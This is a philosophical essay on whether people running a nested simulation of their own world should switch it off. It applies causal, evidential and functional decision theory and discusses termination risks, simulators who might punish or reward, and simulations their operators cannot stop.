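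Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, defends a similar view with a story about a symmetric universe. A man crossing a plain comes to what looks like a mirror, but when he pushes his hand against it, he feels flesh. The other half of the universe contains his exact double, who does everything he does. If he kills a bird with a stone, his double kills another. He has caused only one death, but Leslie says he has *ensured* both, so if he wants a bird dead in the other half, he only has to kill one in his own. Leslie calls his relation to the second death *quasi-causation*.

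Lewis could accept every event in this story and still deny that the second bird gives the man a reason to throw. The story is persuasive because it would feel odd to watch a double copy your every movement for hours and then plan as if the double might do anything.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third theory, *functional decision theory*. They treat a person's way of deciding as a mathematical function that takes what she knows and wants and returns an action. In their view, she should ask which output of that function would have the best results, counting its effects everywhere something computes the function.

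Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither affects the other, but if both are working and one shows 7,336, the other does too. They call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. If both calculators are also pink, that match is a coincidence, and one could have been green without changing the other. A functional decision theorist takes account of subjunctive dependence and ignores coincidental matches. She therefore cooperates with her twin. She also takes only the opaque box, because an accurate predictor has in effect worked out her decision in advance.

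Evidential and functional decision theorists make the same choices in those two cases, but they differ about the *smoking lesion*. In this thought experiment, smoking is harmless, but a lesion in the arteries makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer. Under the simplest evidential theory, people should abstain because smoking would be evidence that they have the lesion, even though abstaining doesn't protect them. A functional decision theorist who enjoys smoking smokes, because the lesion isn't computing her decision. Some evidential decision theorists reply that she already has evidence of the lesion from feeling the craving, so smoking adds none.

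A stack of simulations could contain something like the lesion. Suppose a gas leak affects either every laboratory in a stack or none of them. The gas makes operators gloomy and inclined to switch things off, and it corrodes the machines until they fail. An operator who turns off her simulation then has evidence that the machine above her is about to fail. But leaving hers on wouldn't protect the machine above, so a functional decision theorist would ignore this correlation. In the story, by contrast, the choices are correlated because the people above are working through the same argument about the same switch, so evidential and functional decision theorists both have a reason to leave the machine on.

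Functional decision theory requires asking what would happen if a function gave a different output. But a function's output is logically necessary, so this is like asking what would follow if 6,288 and 1,048 didn't add up to 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning and call this their theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory. They answer that people manage it in practice, as when mathematicians work out what would follow from a conjecture that may turn out to be false.

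The operators' choices would still match if they each decided by tossing a coin. If the levels are exact copies and nothing happens by chance, the coin lands the same way at every level.

### What the fear is worth

Suppose there are ten simulated levels, each with operators who have seen the object and run a simulation of their own. Nobody in the simulation that level 10 runs has a machine, so that world isn't one of the ten. An operator is equally likely to be at any of the ten levels. Her world's survival is worth 100 to her, and turning off her simulation gains her 1, perhaps by saving electricity. To keep the sums simple, assume she gets that 1 even if her world ends, and that she considers only the level directly above hers.

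She is at one of levels 2 to 10 with probability 0.9, in which case the people directly above her face the same choice. She is at level 1 with probability 0.1, in which case the people directly above her are at level 0, where no object appeared. Let r be the probability that people who face her choice make the same one, whichever she makes, and suppose level 0 leaves its machine on.

If she turns hers off, the chance that the people above do the same and end her world is 0.9r, for an expected loss of 90r. If she leaves it on, they end her world only if they choose differently, for an expected loss of 90(1 − r). Turning it off therefore raises her expected loss by 90r − 90(1 − r) = 90(2r − 1).

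| Chance that the people above match her (r) | Expected loss from turning off | Result once she adds the gain of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | worse by 89 |
| 0.9 | 72 | worse by 71 |
| 0.8 | 54 | worse by 53 |
| 0.6 | 18 | worse by 17 |
| 0.506 | about 1 | about even |
| 0.5 | 0 | better by 1 |

The prediction needs to be only slightly more reliable than chance for the evidential and causal answers to differ. Lewis showed that they differ whenever its reliability is more than (1 + v)/2, where v is the value of the small prize divided by that of the large one. For prizes of a thousand and a million dollars, this threshold is 0.5005. The operator's large prize is worth 90 because the people above face her choice only nine times in ten, so v is 1/90 and the threshold is about 0.506.

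A functional decision theorist gets the same figures, as long as r measures how often the people above match her *because* they reason as she does. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which two players' decisions are 80 percent correlated. A player who considers cooperating therefore estimates an 80 percent chance that her opponent will cooperate too. She cooperates only if the correlation is real and strong enough to make cooperating the better choice.

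A causal decision theorist doesn't count this loss as a reason against pressing the switch. If she thinks that people who face her choice turn off their machine with probability q, her expected loss is 90q whether or not she presses it. Pressing it gains her 1, so she presses it.

It is easy to overestimate r when most operators make the same choice. Suppose 95 percent of operators leave their machines on and each decides independently. Any two of them then make the same choice about 90 percent of the time. But the people above leave theirs on with probability 0.95 whatever she does, so her choice is no evidence about theirs. This is why Lewis defined reliability as the average of the probability of a match if she turns hers off and the probability of a match if she leaves it on. Here those probabilities are 0.05 and 0.95, so r is 0.5 and the loss is zero.

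Counting every level above hers changes the numbers but not the conclusion. If each simulated level above matches her independently with probability 0.9, an operator who leaves her machine on has a 65 percent chance of surviving, averaged over the ten levels, because any one of the levels above might fail to match. If she turns it off, her chance is 11 percent. The expected loss falls from 72 to 54, and the break-even point rises only to about 0.513.

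If the operators at all ten levels are selfish causal decision theorists, they all press the switch and nine of the ten simulated worlds end. If they are all functional decision theorists, none of them press it. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this kind of result the best argument for their theory, since its followers get more of what they want. Causal decision theorists reply that some situations reward irrational people, who are still irrational. An operator at level 5 could add that level 4 would have ended her world even if she had left her own machine on. She is right that she couldn't have saved it alone, but the operators at level 4 used the same reasoning about level 3 when they ended her world.

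An operator who can't decide between the theories might weigh their verdicts by how likely she thinks each theory is to be right. In the example with r at 0.9, she should then leave the machine on unless she is about 98.6 percent sure that correlations don't matter. Some philosophers doubt that stakes can be compared across theories in this way. If they can, even someone who mostly agrees with Lewis should be reluctant to press the switch for a gain of 1.

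### If she is still there on Wednesday

These calculations assume that every level decides at the same moment. But in a delayed self-simulation, each level runs behind the one above it. If an operator's exact counterparts above her had turned off their machine at noon on their Wednesday, her world would have stopped on Tuesday. An operator considering her switch at noon on Wednesday can therefore rule out that they did.

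Her position now resembles a variant of Newcomb's problem that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, in which both boxes are transparent. The woman can see the million before she chooses. The predictor put it there only if he expected her to leave the thousand behind on seeing both boxes full. Causal and evidential decision theorists both take both boxes, because taking the thousand neither removes the million nor gives any evidence that it is missing. A functional decision theorist still leaves the thousand, because people who would take it hardly ever find the million there.

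An evidential decision theorist who has reached Wednesday noon has no more reason than a causal one to fear that her counterparts ended her world at that hour, so both can press the switch. But if everyone in a stack of exact copies reasons like this, only the people at level 0 ever reach Wednesday noon, and everyone else disappears on Tuesday, before making any decision. A functional decision theorist therefore leaves the machine on.

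Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that most people think it rational to take both transparent boxes. The operator at the switch on Wednesday has already survived the danger, and it is hard to see why she should give up even a small gain because of what would have happened on Tuesday. They answer that an agent who predictably reasons this way will usually not reach Wednesday.

### The special position of level 0

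In the story, the operators at level 0 add an object to their simulation, and nothing appears in their own room. Someone may still be simulating them for another purpose, but they now know they are not one of the copies, which is enough to remove the fear. They have no counterparts above whose choice would match theirs, so turning off their machine would neither cause their own end nor be evidence of it. They also don't have to make the same choice as the operators at other levels, because without an object in the room they face a different problem.

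With ten simulated levels, four patterns of choice show how much depends on the top.

| Who turns off their machine | Worlds that survive | Simulated levels that survive |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | levels 0 to 10 | ten |
| only level 0 | level 0 | none |
| every level except level 0 | levels 0 and 1 | one |
| every level | level 0 | none |

The second and fourth rows have the same result because the simulated operators' choices don't matter once level 0 has turned off its machine. In the third row, the operators at level 1 press their switch and survive, though they were as frightened as everyone below them. They were wrong to think the people above would do the same.

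Fear can therefore stop simulated operators from turning off level 2 and the levels below it, but it can't stop the operators at level 0. If they turn off their machine, every simulated world ends. If they do so with probability p, the loss of 72 in the example shrinks to 72(1 − p), which is 36 at p = 0.5. Once p is above about 98.6 percent, the loss is less than 1, and even an evidential decision theorist would press the switch, because her world is almost certainly about to end anyway.

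She can't observe p, but she knows a lot about the people at level 0. Until the object appeared, they had the same upbringing, colleagues and opinions about simulated people as she did, so she can ask herself what she would have done if nothing had appeared in the room. If only fear is stopping her from turning off her machine, then the operators at level 0, who share her character but not her fear, have probably turned theirs off or soon will. If she would have left it running for the sake of the people inside, they will probably leave theirs running too.

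Functional decision theory might also give level 0 a reason that doesn't depend on kindness. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss Derek Parfit's puzzle, in which a driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers her a lift if she will pay $1,000 on reaching the city. The driver can tell with 99 percent accuracy whether her promise to pay is sincere. A causal or evidential decision theorist would see no reason to pay once she was safe, so she can't honestly promise to, and the driver leaves her behind. A functional decision theorist would pay, because she acts as she would have bound herself to act beforehand.

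Before anyone adds an object, the operators don't know their level. With ten simulated levels below level 0, an operator could be at any of eleven. She might consider binding herself to leave her machine running if she turns out to be at level 0, where she would otherwise turn it off. There is a 1 in 11 chance that she is at level 0 and bears the loss, which makes the expected loss 0.09. There is a 10 in 11 chance that she is at a lower level and that her duplicate at level 0 has bound herself in the same way, which makes the expected gain about 91. A functional decision theorist would bind herself, and would leave the machine running at level 0 even if she had forgotten to do so. An evidential decision theorist would also bind herself, but without the binding she would change her mind once no object appeared and she learned she was at level 0.

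A causal decision theorist wouldn't bind herself. Her promise takes effect only if she is at level 0, where she loses 1 by keeping it and gains nothing. In this respect the operators' case is harder than Parfit's, where even a causal decision theorist would want to bind herself to get out of the desert. Also, the traveller who reaches the city is alive because the driver expected her to pay, whereas the operator at level 0 would be alive whatever anyone expected of her. She would be giving something up because she might have been someone else. Anyone who finds that reason unpersuasive has to rely on the operator at level 0 caring about the people below.

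The operators at level 0 can learn that they are at the top only by testing for it, so until someone adds an object, they have the same reasons to be careful as everyone else.

### Copies that don't quite match

If each world is smaller than the one that hosts it, as Aaronson expects, then no two levels are identical, but their choices would still be correlated. Leslie imagines two computers that each fail to copy a man's choices 8 percent of the time, one because its electricity supply is irregular and the other because its model of him is crude. He sees no difference between them that should affect what the man does. Two people also don't need similar brains to behave alike. Leslie mentions that people educated at military academies and British public schools can say and do "quite ludicrously similar" things.

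Two people can also do the same thing without any correlation that matters. In Leslie's example, one man swallows twenty aspirins because he thinks they will cure him, and another because he hopes they will kill him. If the people simulating the operators are historians who will turn off their machine when their grant runs out, their decision doesn't depend on the operators' reasoning, even if both groups turn off their machines at the same time.

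Operators' knowledge of their place in the stack matters more than small physical differences. Suppose all the operators have learned their level's number from letters sent from above. Those at level 1 know that the people above them face a different choice, so a selfish operator there has nothing to fear from pressing her own switch, and she presses it. The operators at level 2 can work this out, so their own decision is no longer a sign of what level 1 will do. They have no selfish reason to hold back either, and the same reasoning applies at every level below.

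This argument works only if everyone is selfish and sure that everyone above is too. It also fails if the operators choose a single rule for whatever number they might receive, as functional decision theorists would. Still, letters that seem considerate could remove the uncertainty that was keeping the machines on.

The worlds in a stack might also repeat in a cycle. If they alternate between two kinds, an operator's nearest duplicate is two levels up. If that duplicate turns off her machine, she ends both the level directly below her and the operator's. The operators at levels 1 and 2 have no duplicates above them who have seen the object, but those at the other eight levels do. Counting only the nearest duplicate, the expected loss from turning off is 80(2r − 1), or 64 when r is 0.9. Longer cycles leave more levels without a duplicate above them, and with ten simulated levels, a cycle of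 ten means that no level has one. If the chain never settles into a pattern, there may be no exact duplicates, and the argument then depends on how similarly different people reason about turning off their machines.

### Two machines in every world

In an online discussion of the story, someone asked what would happen if two groups had built such computers independently. Each world would then contain two machines, A and B, each running a world with two machines of its own. There would be two worlds at level 1, four at level 2 and so on up to 1,024 at level 10, for a total of 2,046 simulated worlds. Only the two at level 1 are directly below level 0, so an operator who is equally likely to be in any of the 2,046 can be 99.9 percent sure that the people above her are simulated too. If r is 0.9, her expected loss from turning off both machines is about 80 instead of 72.

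She might consider turning off only one of her two machines. Suppose the operators in every world put an object in world A and nothing in world B. An operator who sees an object appear knows that machine A runs her world. That doesn't make it safe for everyone in her position to turn off machine B, because the world that hosts hers may itself run on a machine B. If the people above that world turn theirs off, her world ends too. If the operators in every world, including level 0, kept A and turned off B, only ten of the 2,046 simulated worlds would survive, one at each level.

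To know whether she was safe, she would need her world's complete address, such as an A-world inside a B-world inside another B-world. More objects and letters could reveal it, but each one would make the worlds less alike, and one participant in the discussion thought their inhabitants would probably end up killing each other. He suggested that everyone always do the same thing to both machines. The two branches then stay identical, so the tree behaves like a single stack.

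If separate teams control the two machines, the correlation is weaker. An operator on team A may live in a world that team B runs. Her decision is evidence of what her counterpart one level up will do with machine A, but her world may depend on machine B.

### Whether the argument extends to kindness

The same reasoning could apply to anything operators do to the people below them. Suppose operators can send down the formula for a vaccine. The effort of sending it is a loss of 1, and receiving it is a gain of 20. With ten simulated levels and r at 0.9, an operator who sends it raises her expected benefit from above by 0.9 × 20 × 0.8, or 14.4. Evidential and functional decision theorists would send it for selfish reasons, while a causal decision theorist would need another motive.

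If the machines run without delay, the operators find out at once whether they are getting help, because any formula from above appears just as they send their own. If nothing arrives, they have sent help without getting any, as level 0 always does.

Because choices at different levels are correlated, operators have a reason to treat the people below as they would want the people above to treat them, which doesn't always mean helping. An operator who would hate to have strangers rearranging her world has a reason to leave the people below alone. The operators have already treated those people badly by running the simulation from the Big Bang to the present, which put them through every plague and war in the operators' own history. If the people above ran the same program, they did this to the operators too.

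Leslie thinks that correlation also increases moral responsibility. When the man in the symmetric universe commits a murder, his double does too, so he has ensured two deaths but caused only one. Leslie sees no strong reason to treat responsibility for ensuring a death as entirely different from responsibility for causing one, and he denies that sharing responsibility with a double makes anyone less responsible.

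An operator's switch directly ends nine of the ten simulated worlds if she is at level 1, none if she is at level 10, and an average of 4.5 across the ten levels. If the other operators are sure to do as she does, then by Leslie's reckoning she is responsible for the end of nine worlds whatever her level. All ten groups of operators would be responsible for the same nine worlds, so adding their totals to get ninety would count each world ten times.

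Someone who rejects all of this can still have a strong moral reason to leave the machine on. At any level with people below it, including level 0, turning off the machine does cause those people's world to end, and a causal decision theorist who cares about them has to take that into account.

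## Would those who simulate us react to what we do with our simulation?

If the people simulating the operators' world are historians with a research plan, their choices may have nothing to do with how the operators reason about turning off their own simulation. But the historians watch the operators' world, and may turn it off if they see something that spoils their research or slows down their computer. This is called *termination risk*. Where it depends on what the operators do, it is an ordinary causal danger, which even a causal decision theorist has to take into account.

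### Greene's warning about finding out

In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, Greene (2018) argues that testing whether we live in a simulation may not be worth the danger. He first considers why people would simulate the past. A historian who wants to know what caused the First World War can't rerun 1914, but she could simulate it many times with different starting conditions and look for trends. Someone who wants only entertainment needs just one or a few runs. Greene therefore thinks we should start by assuming that a simulation like ours is at least as likely to serve research as entertainment.

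The historian's method works only if the simulated people behave as people at level 0 would. If they find physical evidence that they are simulated, and this changes their history, that run no longer helps to explain the war, so she has a reason to end it. Greene allows an exception for simulations designed to show what people do when they find out. He also thinks philosophical arguments about simulation are safe, because people at level 0 have the same arguments.

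He compares a physical test to finding out whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. If the gun doesn't fire, the player has only weak evidence that it is empty, and if it does, the player dies. Similarly, a test that finds nothing is only weak evidence that we aren't simulated, since a simulation might leave no traces, while a test that finds something might lead the simulators to end our world.

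Greene doesn't claim that this is likely. He relies on a rule he thinks scientists already follow, that running an experiment is irrational unless it is exceedingly unlikely to destroy us. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up, physicists checked whether its collisions could be dangerous and concluded that they posed no threat. Greene argues that if they had found even a 0.001 percent chance of catastrophe, only extreme benefits could have justified going ahead. Bostrom agrees that we probably shouldn't run a test that would give a clear answer, though he doubts that anyone could design one.

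The object test in the story is less dangerous than a search for traces of the host. Such a search might expose simulators who want to stay hidden, whereas an object appears only if somebody above puts it there, and doing so already disturbs the history they are running. The operators have more reason to worry that the experiment is over. If the people above saved the simulation before adding the object, they might discard the altered run and return to the save, whatever the operators do with their own switch.

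### Why simulators might not mind

The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Andrew Latham think Greene's fear is unfounded. Edge (2024) recounts their argument in *Testing the Simulation Hypothesis*: people who learned they were simulated would still have to deal with climate change, pandemics and war, so history might go on much as before. If the discovery changed history, the simulators might want to see how, and might even end simulations whose people seem unlikely to find out.

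In a stack with ten simulated levels, the people who run nine of those levels are simulated themselves. Those who know they are simulated have a reason to be curious about how others react to the same discovery. Greene replies that the simulators might still be studying something else, such as how a particular scandal unfolds, and that the discovery would disrupt that study. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham answer that a scandal could equally disrupt a study of the discovery.

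They conclude that the discovery will either make no difference to what the simulators care about or make a difference that might interest them. This leaves out the possibility Greene has in mind, that the difference would annoy them. But their argument weakens his rule, because failing to find out may be dangerous too. If 2 percent of simulators would end a world because its people found out, and 1 percent would end it because they didn't, finding out raises the risk by one percentage point. If the figures are reversed, finding out lowers the risk by the same amount, and nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

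In *Don't Fear The Simulators*, Scott Alexander replies to a newspaper article in which Greene repeated his warning. He argues that simulators who would notice our discovery must be watching us closely, so they would know about the experiment years in advance. They could correct the flaw it was meant to detect, or make the instruments give the wrong result. They would also presumably be running thousands or millions of worlds. People in many of those worlds would try the same experiment, so the simulators would have dealt with the problem long ago. Edge adds that making a machine malfunction wastes much less than deleting a universe. He also says that if he ran a simulation, he would be protective of people who worked out that they were in it, because he could learn more from them than from people who hadn't.

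Some simulators would pay less attention. A commenter on Alexander's essay recalled running hundreds of thousands of simulations in graduate school and scrapping most of them. If a student like that is simulating us, she may not look at the results until the run is over, and may then start again because half the output wasn't saved. Since she wouldn't be watching, she would neither punish us for finding out that we're simulated nor protect us.

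Edge's broader complaint is that the fear depends on four assumptions: advanced simulators exist, we live in one of their simulations, they run it for research or entertainment, and we can do something that ruins it for them. If each had an even chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be 1 in 16. Operators who have seen the object already know that somebody is simulating them, which settles the first two assumptions, so for them the chance would be 1 in 4. Edge's complaint therefore gives us a better reason to ignore the danger than it gives them.

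### The danger of running a simulation at all

Greene's second warning is about running simulations. He imagines a computer scientist called Margaret, who has written a program that would simulate her past life millions of times, with different starting conditions and chance events. To prevent endless nesting, the program ends any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run the program. Margaret can't tell whether she is at level 0. Running the program is worth 1 to her if she is at level 0, and −1 if she is simulated, because her own simulation would then end. Not running it is worth 0.

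If s is the probability that Margaret is simulated, given that she decides to run the program, then running it is worth (1 − s) − s = 1 − 2s on average. She expects the Margaret at level 0 to decide as she does, for the same reasons. If she runs it, there are probably millions of simulated Margarets and only one at level 0, so s is close to 1 and the average is close to −1. An evidential decision theorist therefore doesn't run it.

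A causal decision theorist runs the program only if she thinks the chance that running it would kill her is below one half. But her estimate of that chance changes as she makes up her mind. The surer she is that she will run the program, the surer she becomes that she is simulated, which is a reason not to run it. Once she leans towards not running it, she becomes surer that she is at level 0, where running it is safe. Some causal decision theorists think their theory gives her no stable answer.

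Greene assumes that people about to run such simulations should conclude that they are probably simulated. Thomas (2021), in *Simulation Expectation*, denies that running simulations must raise the odds of being in one. The operators don't need to settle this dispute, because they have already learned from the object that they are simulated.

The operators also differ from Margaret because they have already started their simulation and survived. So nobody at a level above them ends a world as soon as its people start a simulation. Greene points out that simulators might allow only a limited number of levels. If so, the danger may come when the people in the operators' simulation start one of their own. The operators could prevent that by turning off their simulation first, but they don't know whether there is a limit or how many levels it allows.

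### When a nested simulation costs the host anything

Simulators might impose such a limit to save computing power, since everything that any level computes ultimately runs on a machine at level 0. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, suggested that simulating even one technologically mature civilisation might take too much computing power. If so, we should expect our simulators to end our world when we are about to become such a civilisation. Greene notes that programmers usually terminate a program that exhausts a computer's resources. Simulators could instead change the simulated physics so that such machines don't work, or change people so that they don't want to build them, but historians would then learn much less about real history from the simulation.

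Operators who believe this might turn off their simulation to reduce the computation their world requires. Whether that works depends on what the host computes. If the host computes what every particle does at every step, turning off the simulation doesn't help, because the host does the same work whether the operators' machine is running, idle or in pieces. Simulating a microchip takes no more work than simulating the same number of particles in a heap of sand. Similarly, a computer that plays the Game of Life on a grid of a million cells updates a million cells at each step, whether the pattern on them is a mess or a working computer.

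The operators' simulation gives the host more work only if the host takes shortcuts elsewhere. A host that approximates sand but carries out every calculation of a computer has more to do when the computer is busy. In *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019) estimate that the Bitcoin network performed about 10²³ operations a second in 2019, which they think a host couldn't easily approximate. They put the requirement for simulating one human mind at between 10¹⁵ and 10²⁰ operations a second. Our world has kept running even though, by these figures, Bitcoin was already as demanding as between a thousand and a hundred million extra people.

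Every level below the operators runs on their machine, so all those levels together can't use more than its full capacity. If it can perform 10²⁵ operations a second, that is the limit whatever it is running. Greene argues that simulations are a special danger because their demands grow without limit as each level starts its own, whereas a giant computer that proves theorems needs only a limited amount of power. But nested simulations put no more load on the host than a theorem-prover that keeps the same machine equally busy. The demand keeps growing only if people keep building more machines. Greene also worries about an infinite loop, but that would happen only if the host had to finish every inner simulation before it could continue. In a delayed simulation, each level just falls further behind.

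| How the host works | Work that the operators' simulation adds | What turning it off saves |
|---|---|---|
| It computes every particle at every step | none | nothing |
| It approximates most things but carries out every calculation of the operators' machine | up to the machine's full capacity | that work, unless the machine gets another task |
| It makes up whatever appears on the operators' screen | little | little |
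| It has unlimited power, as in the story | some, but it has power to spare | nothing that matters |

If the host makes up what is on the screen, there may be nobody inside the simulation for the operators to harm. Only a host of the second kind gives the operators a reason to turn off a simulation with people in it.

Even then, turning the simulation off may not be enough. The journalist John Tierney, whom Greene quotes, imagined our world ending with the message "Insufficient Memory to Continue Simulation" on somebody's computer. If the host is short of memory, the operators would also have to delete their simulation's saved state, which still takes up space. The simulators may have gentler solutions. Bostrom notes that they could end a civilisation that had come to need too many resources to simulate, without necessarily ending the people in it.

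### Ten ways for a simulated world to end

Turchin and colleagues list ten termination risks and rank them from most to least probable in their judgement. They put overload first because they think it follows from the simulation argument. The support for the other nine varies, and most of the risks don't depend on whether the operators use their off switch.

| Risk, in their order | What it rests on | Whether the operators' switch could change it |
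|---|---|---|
| The host runs out of computing power | argument, if its power is limited | yes, if the host takes shortcuts |
| The simulation studies the arrival of advanced AI and ends soon after it | argument about cost, conjecture about purpose | perhaps, by saving power |
| The simulation studies global catastrophes | conjecture about purpose | not in any known way |
| Glitches or viruses build up | conjecture, mainly about simulations that nobody looks after | not in any known way |
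| The people inside find out | argument, if the research requires that they don't know | no, because they already know |
| The simulation has done its job | argument that most jobs end, conjecture about which job it is | unknown |
| An accident, such as a power cut | argument, since any machine can fail | no |
| Someone turns off a higher level | argument from how a stack works | not by any causal route, unless the people there react to it |
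| Everyone inside has died, or all natural processes have stopped | argument, though simulators could keep an empty world running | no |
| The world crosses some unknown threshold | conjecture | unknown |

The best-supported risks are therefore ones that the operators can do little about. These risks can be large in a delayed stack, because a self-simulation on an ordinary computer lags behind the world it copies. If each level runs at a third of the speed of the one above, one year at level 3 takes 27 years at level 0. If the machine at level 0 has a 1 percent chance of failing permanently in each of those years, level 3 has a 24 percent chance of ending before its people finish one year. Turchin and colleagues instead expect time to pass faster in a simulation than outside it, as when someone reads about years of a character's life in one night. In that case, the people inside could live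 through centuries before their host broke down.

### Whether someone above would reward the operators

The people simulating the operators could also judge them. Bostrom speculated in a 2003 paper that if nobody can be sure of being at level 0, everyone has to consider that their simulators might reward or punish them, perhaps for how morally they behave. A reward might be an afterlife in another simulation. Even people at level 0 would have this reason to behave well, since they can't rule out being simulated. Everyone else could take that into account, which would strengthen their own reasons. The result might be a universal ethical rule that it was in everybody's interest to obey.

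A commenter on Alexander's essay objected that we don't know what the simulators consider ethical, and compared them to a God without revelation. Bostrom thinks that simulators might just conceivably reward people by familiar moral standards, especially if they are descended from humans who held them. Turchin and colleagues argue that benevolent simulators would mostly avoid running a world with as much suffering as ours, so any simulators we have are probably more or less indifferent to it.

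Even a judge with familiar moral standards might favor either leaving the simulation on or turning it off. A judge who sees turning off a simulation as mass killing would reward the operators for leaving theirs on. One who thinks it is wrong to put simulated people through plagues and wars might reward them for turning it off, as might one who pays for the computing power. A judge studying nested simulations would want it to continue.

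Greene's rule doesn't help here either, because both choices carry some risk of destruction. He denies that his argument is a version of *Pascal's wager*, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. One standard objection to the wager is that a different god might reward different behaviour. Greene replies that this objection is strong only when the rewards are infinite, because with finite rewards we can weigh the evidence for each possibility. That is true, but the operators have almost no evidence about what their judges want.

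In *How To Live In A Simulation*, the economist Hanson (2001) thinks that, other things being equal, people who might be simulated should care less about others and live more for today. They should make their world look likely to become rich, try to take part in pivotal events, be entertaining and praiseworthy, and keep the famous people around them happy and interested in them. New Scientist (2002) reported his view that people should first work out what the simulation is for, to avoid being deleted. The same article quoted Bostrom as saying that anyone who changed their life because of this would be "a mad loony".

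Hanson's advice gives reasons both for and against turning off the simulation. An operator who cares less about others has less reason to leave the machine on for the people inside, though wanting to seem praiseworthy may be a reason to keep it running. Turning off a universe would be a pivotal event, but an audience might be more entertained by years of argument about whether to do it. A world that runs its own simulations looks rich, but Bostrom (2001) told Hanson in the mailing-list thread *Re: How To Live In A Simulation* that simulators would probably often end worlds that had come to need so much computing power. Hanson thought there was very little chance that any one simulation would continue until its people began large simulations of their own. Robert Bradbury, whom Hanson quotes in the thread, replied that the simulators might want to study exactly this stage.

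Another participant, Hal Finney, counted 21 "if"s in the essay and objected that everything depended on what the simulators wanted. Hanson suggested that if many people in the simulators' own history believed they were simulated, it might be a problem if too few of us did. Mark Walker replied to Hanson that this also depended on the experimenters' motives. Bostrom later wrote that Hanson's considerations may be sound but are weak, and that other considerations partly outweigh them.

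Anyone simulating the operators is running a simulation with people in it and hasn't turned it off. She is unlikely to punish the operators for doing the same, though she might object to the cost. She is more likely to think that turning off a simulation is wrong. This is only a slight reason to leave the machine on, because she may be running the operators' world for reasons unrelated to the people in it, and may plan to end it when she has her results.

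## What if the operators cannot stop it?

The researchers in the story say they can't turn their machine off, but as far as they know the switch works, and only fear stops them from using it. Other operators might press the switch and find that the people inside go on living, or might be unable to keep those people alive when the power fails. Their obligations depend on which kind of control they lack. Operators who can't stop a simulation may still be able to slow it down, change it or send a message into it.

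### A switch inside a simulated world

If the machine at level 0 follows the simulated laws of physics without exception, cutting the power to the computer at level 1 stops its memory from changing, so level 2 stands still. The operators at level 0 would have to intervene to prevent this.

If the operators at level 1 shut down level 2, the people at level 0 could easily keep it running, because their machine already contains everything that describes it. They could copy that description at the moment of the shutdown and continue the simulation separately. They wouldn't need level 1's computer, because Wolpert proves that if one world can simulate a second, and the second can simulate a third, then the first can simulate the third. The people they rescued would notice nothing, though they would now live at level 1, in a separate simulation from the operators who had tried to turn them off.

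Operators may also lose only some of their control. An operator whose stop button is broken may still be able to set the simulation's speed. She can then in effect stop it by slowing it down, but only if there is no minimum speed. At one step a century, for example, her machine will break down before anyone inside finishes a breath.

### Backups and electricity bills

The operators may also be unable to stop the simulation because other people at their own level have copies of it. Suppose ten people each have a copy of its saved state, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of running it one day. The chance that at least one of them does is 65 percent. If one of the ten deletes her copy, that chance falls only to 61 percent.

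Operators who want to keep a simulation going can be just as powerless, because somebody else may own the computer or supply the electricity. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), scanned people live on as computer programs called Copies, and their survival depends on what they can pay. *Attempting Immortality* (Farnell, 2000) describes even the richest Copies as living 17 times more slowly than people outside, and poorer ones more slowly still. An operator who rents her computer can't honestly promise the people inside more time than she can pay for.

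### One world on three hosts

Wolpert uses a graph to show which worlds simulate which. Each world is a point, and an arrow leads from one world to another if the first simulates the second. Several arrows can lead to the same point, because different hosts can run the same world. Those hosts may be in one universe or in several.

For example, the operators at level 1 might run a world called W on host A. Unknown to them, strangers in a distant galaxy in the same universe run W on host B, and a team at level 0 runs it on host C, which is separate from the machine that runs level 1. All three groups started W in the same state, with the same laws, and have never interfered with it.

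| What someone turns off | Runs of W that end | Runs of W that go on |
|---|---|---|
| host A | A | B and C |
| host B | B | A and C |
| host C | C | A and B |
| the machine at level 0 that runs level 1 | A and B | C |

No single switch ends all three runs of W. People at level 0 could end them by turning off both of their machines, but nobody at level 1 can, even if the operators and the strangers find each other and agree. The operators control one run, and turning it off ends W only if every other run has ended.

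Wolpert points out that the hosts could also run the same world at different times without the people in it noticing. If host A has reached Friday, host B has reached Wednesday and host C won't start for another century, turning off A doesn't prevent W's Saturday, because B and C will still reach it. Whether that makes up for the Saturday that A never computes depends on whether a duplicate's life can replace one's own.

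If the operators put an object into the world on host A, that world stops matching the other two. The switch on host A is then the only one at level 1 that can turn off the simulation of the people who saw the object. The story's researchers are in this position unless other teams have interfered in exactly the same way.

Wolpert also imagines two worlds that simulate each other, so that the aliens who run our world are themselves a simulation on one of our computers. Turning off that simulation would end it and any simulations running inside it, but the computer that runs us would keep going, because the aliens above us are a separate run of the same world. Wolpert describes arrangements of this kind as a spiral, in which following the chain of simulations leads to a world indistinguishable from the first except for how fast its time passes.

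### Simulating people whom nobody can see

Operators may also be able to turn the simulation off but unable to see whom this would affect. A computer normally has to decrypt data before it can calculate with them. With *fully homomorphic encryption*, it calculates directly with the encrypted data and produces an encrypted answer. Decrypting this answer with the key gives the same result as an ordinary calculation.

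A toy cipher shows how a machine can add numbers it cannot read. Suppose the secret key is 1,000 and a number is encrypted by adding the key to it, so that 5 becomes 1,005 and 7 becomes 1,007. A machine that doesn't know the key adds these and gets 2,012. The owner of the key subtracts 1,000 twice and gets 12. This cipher is easy to break and works only for addition, but a fully homomorphic scheme is much harder to break and works for any calculation, including the simulation of a world.

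Operators might encrypt a simulation to protect the people inside from spies and blackmailers. Wolpert considers what happens if they then lose the key. The simulation stays perfectly accurate, and life inside seems normal. But to the operators, the simulated world looks like random noise, and they can't read the results without an enormous amount of computing.

The operators still know what they knew when they lost the key. If they saw eight billion people on Monday, they can be fairly sure that billions are still there on Tuesday. But after another thousand simulated years, those people's descendants might be flourishing, enslaved or extinct. The operators could find out by running the world again from its starting state without encryption, but this would put everyone through the same history a second time.

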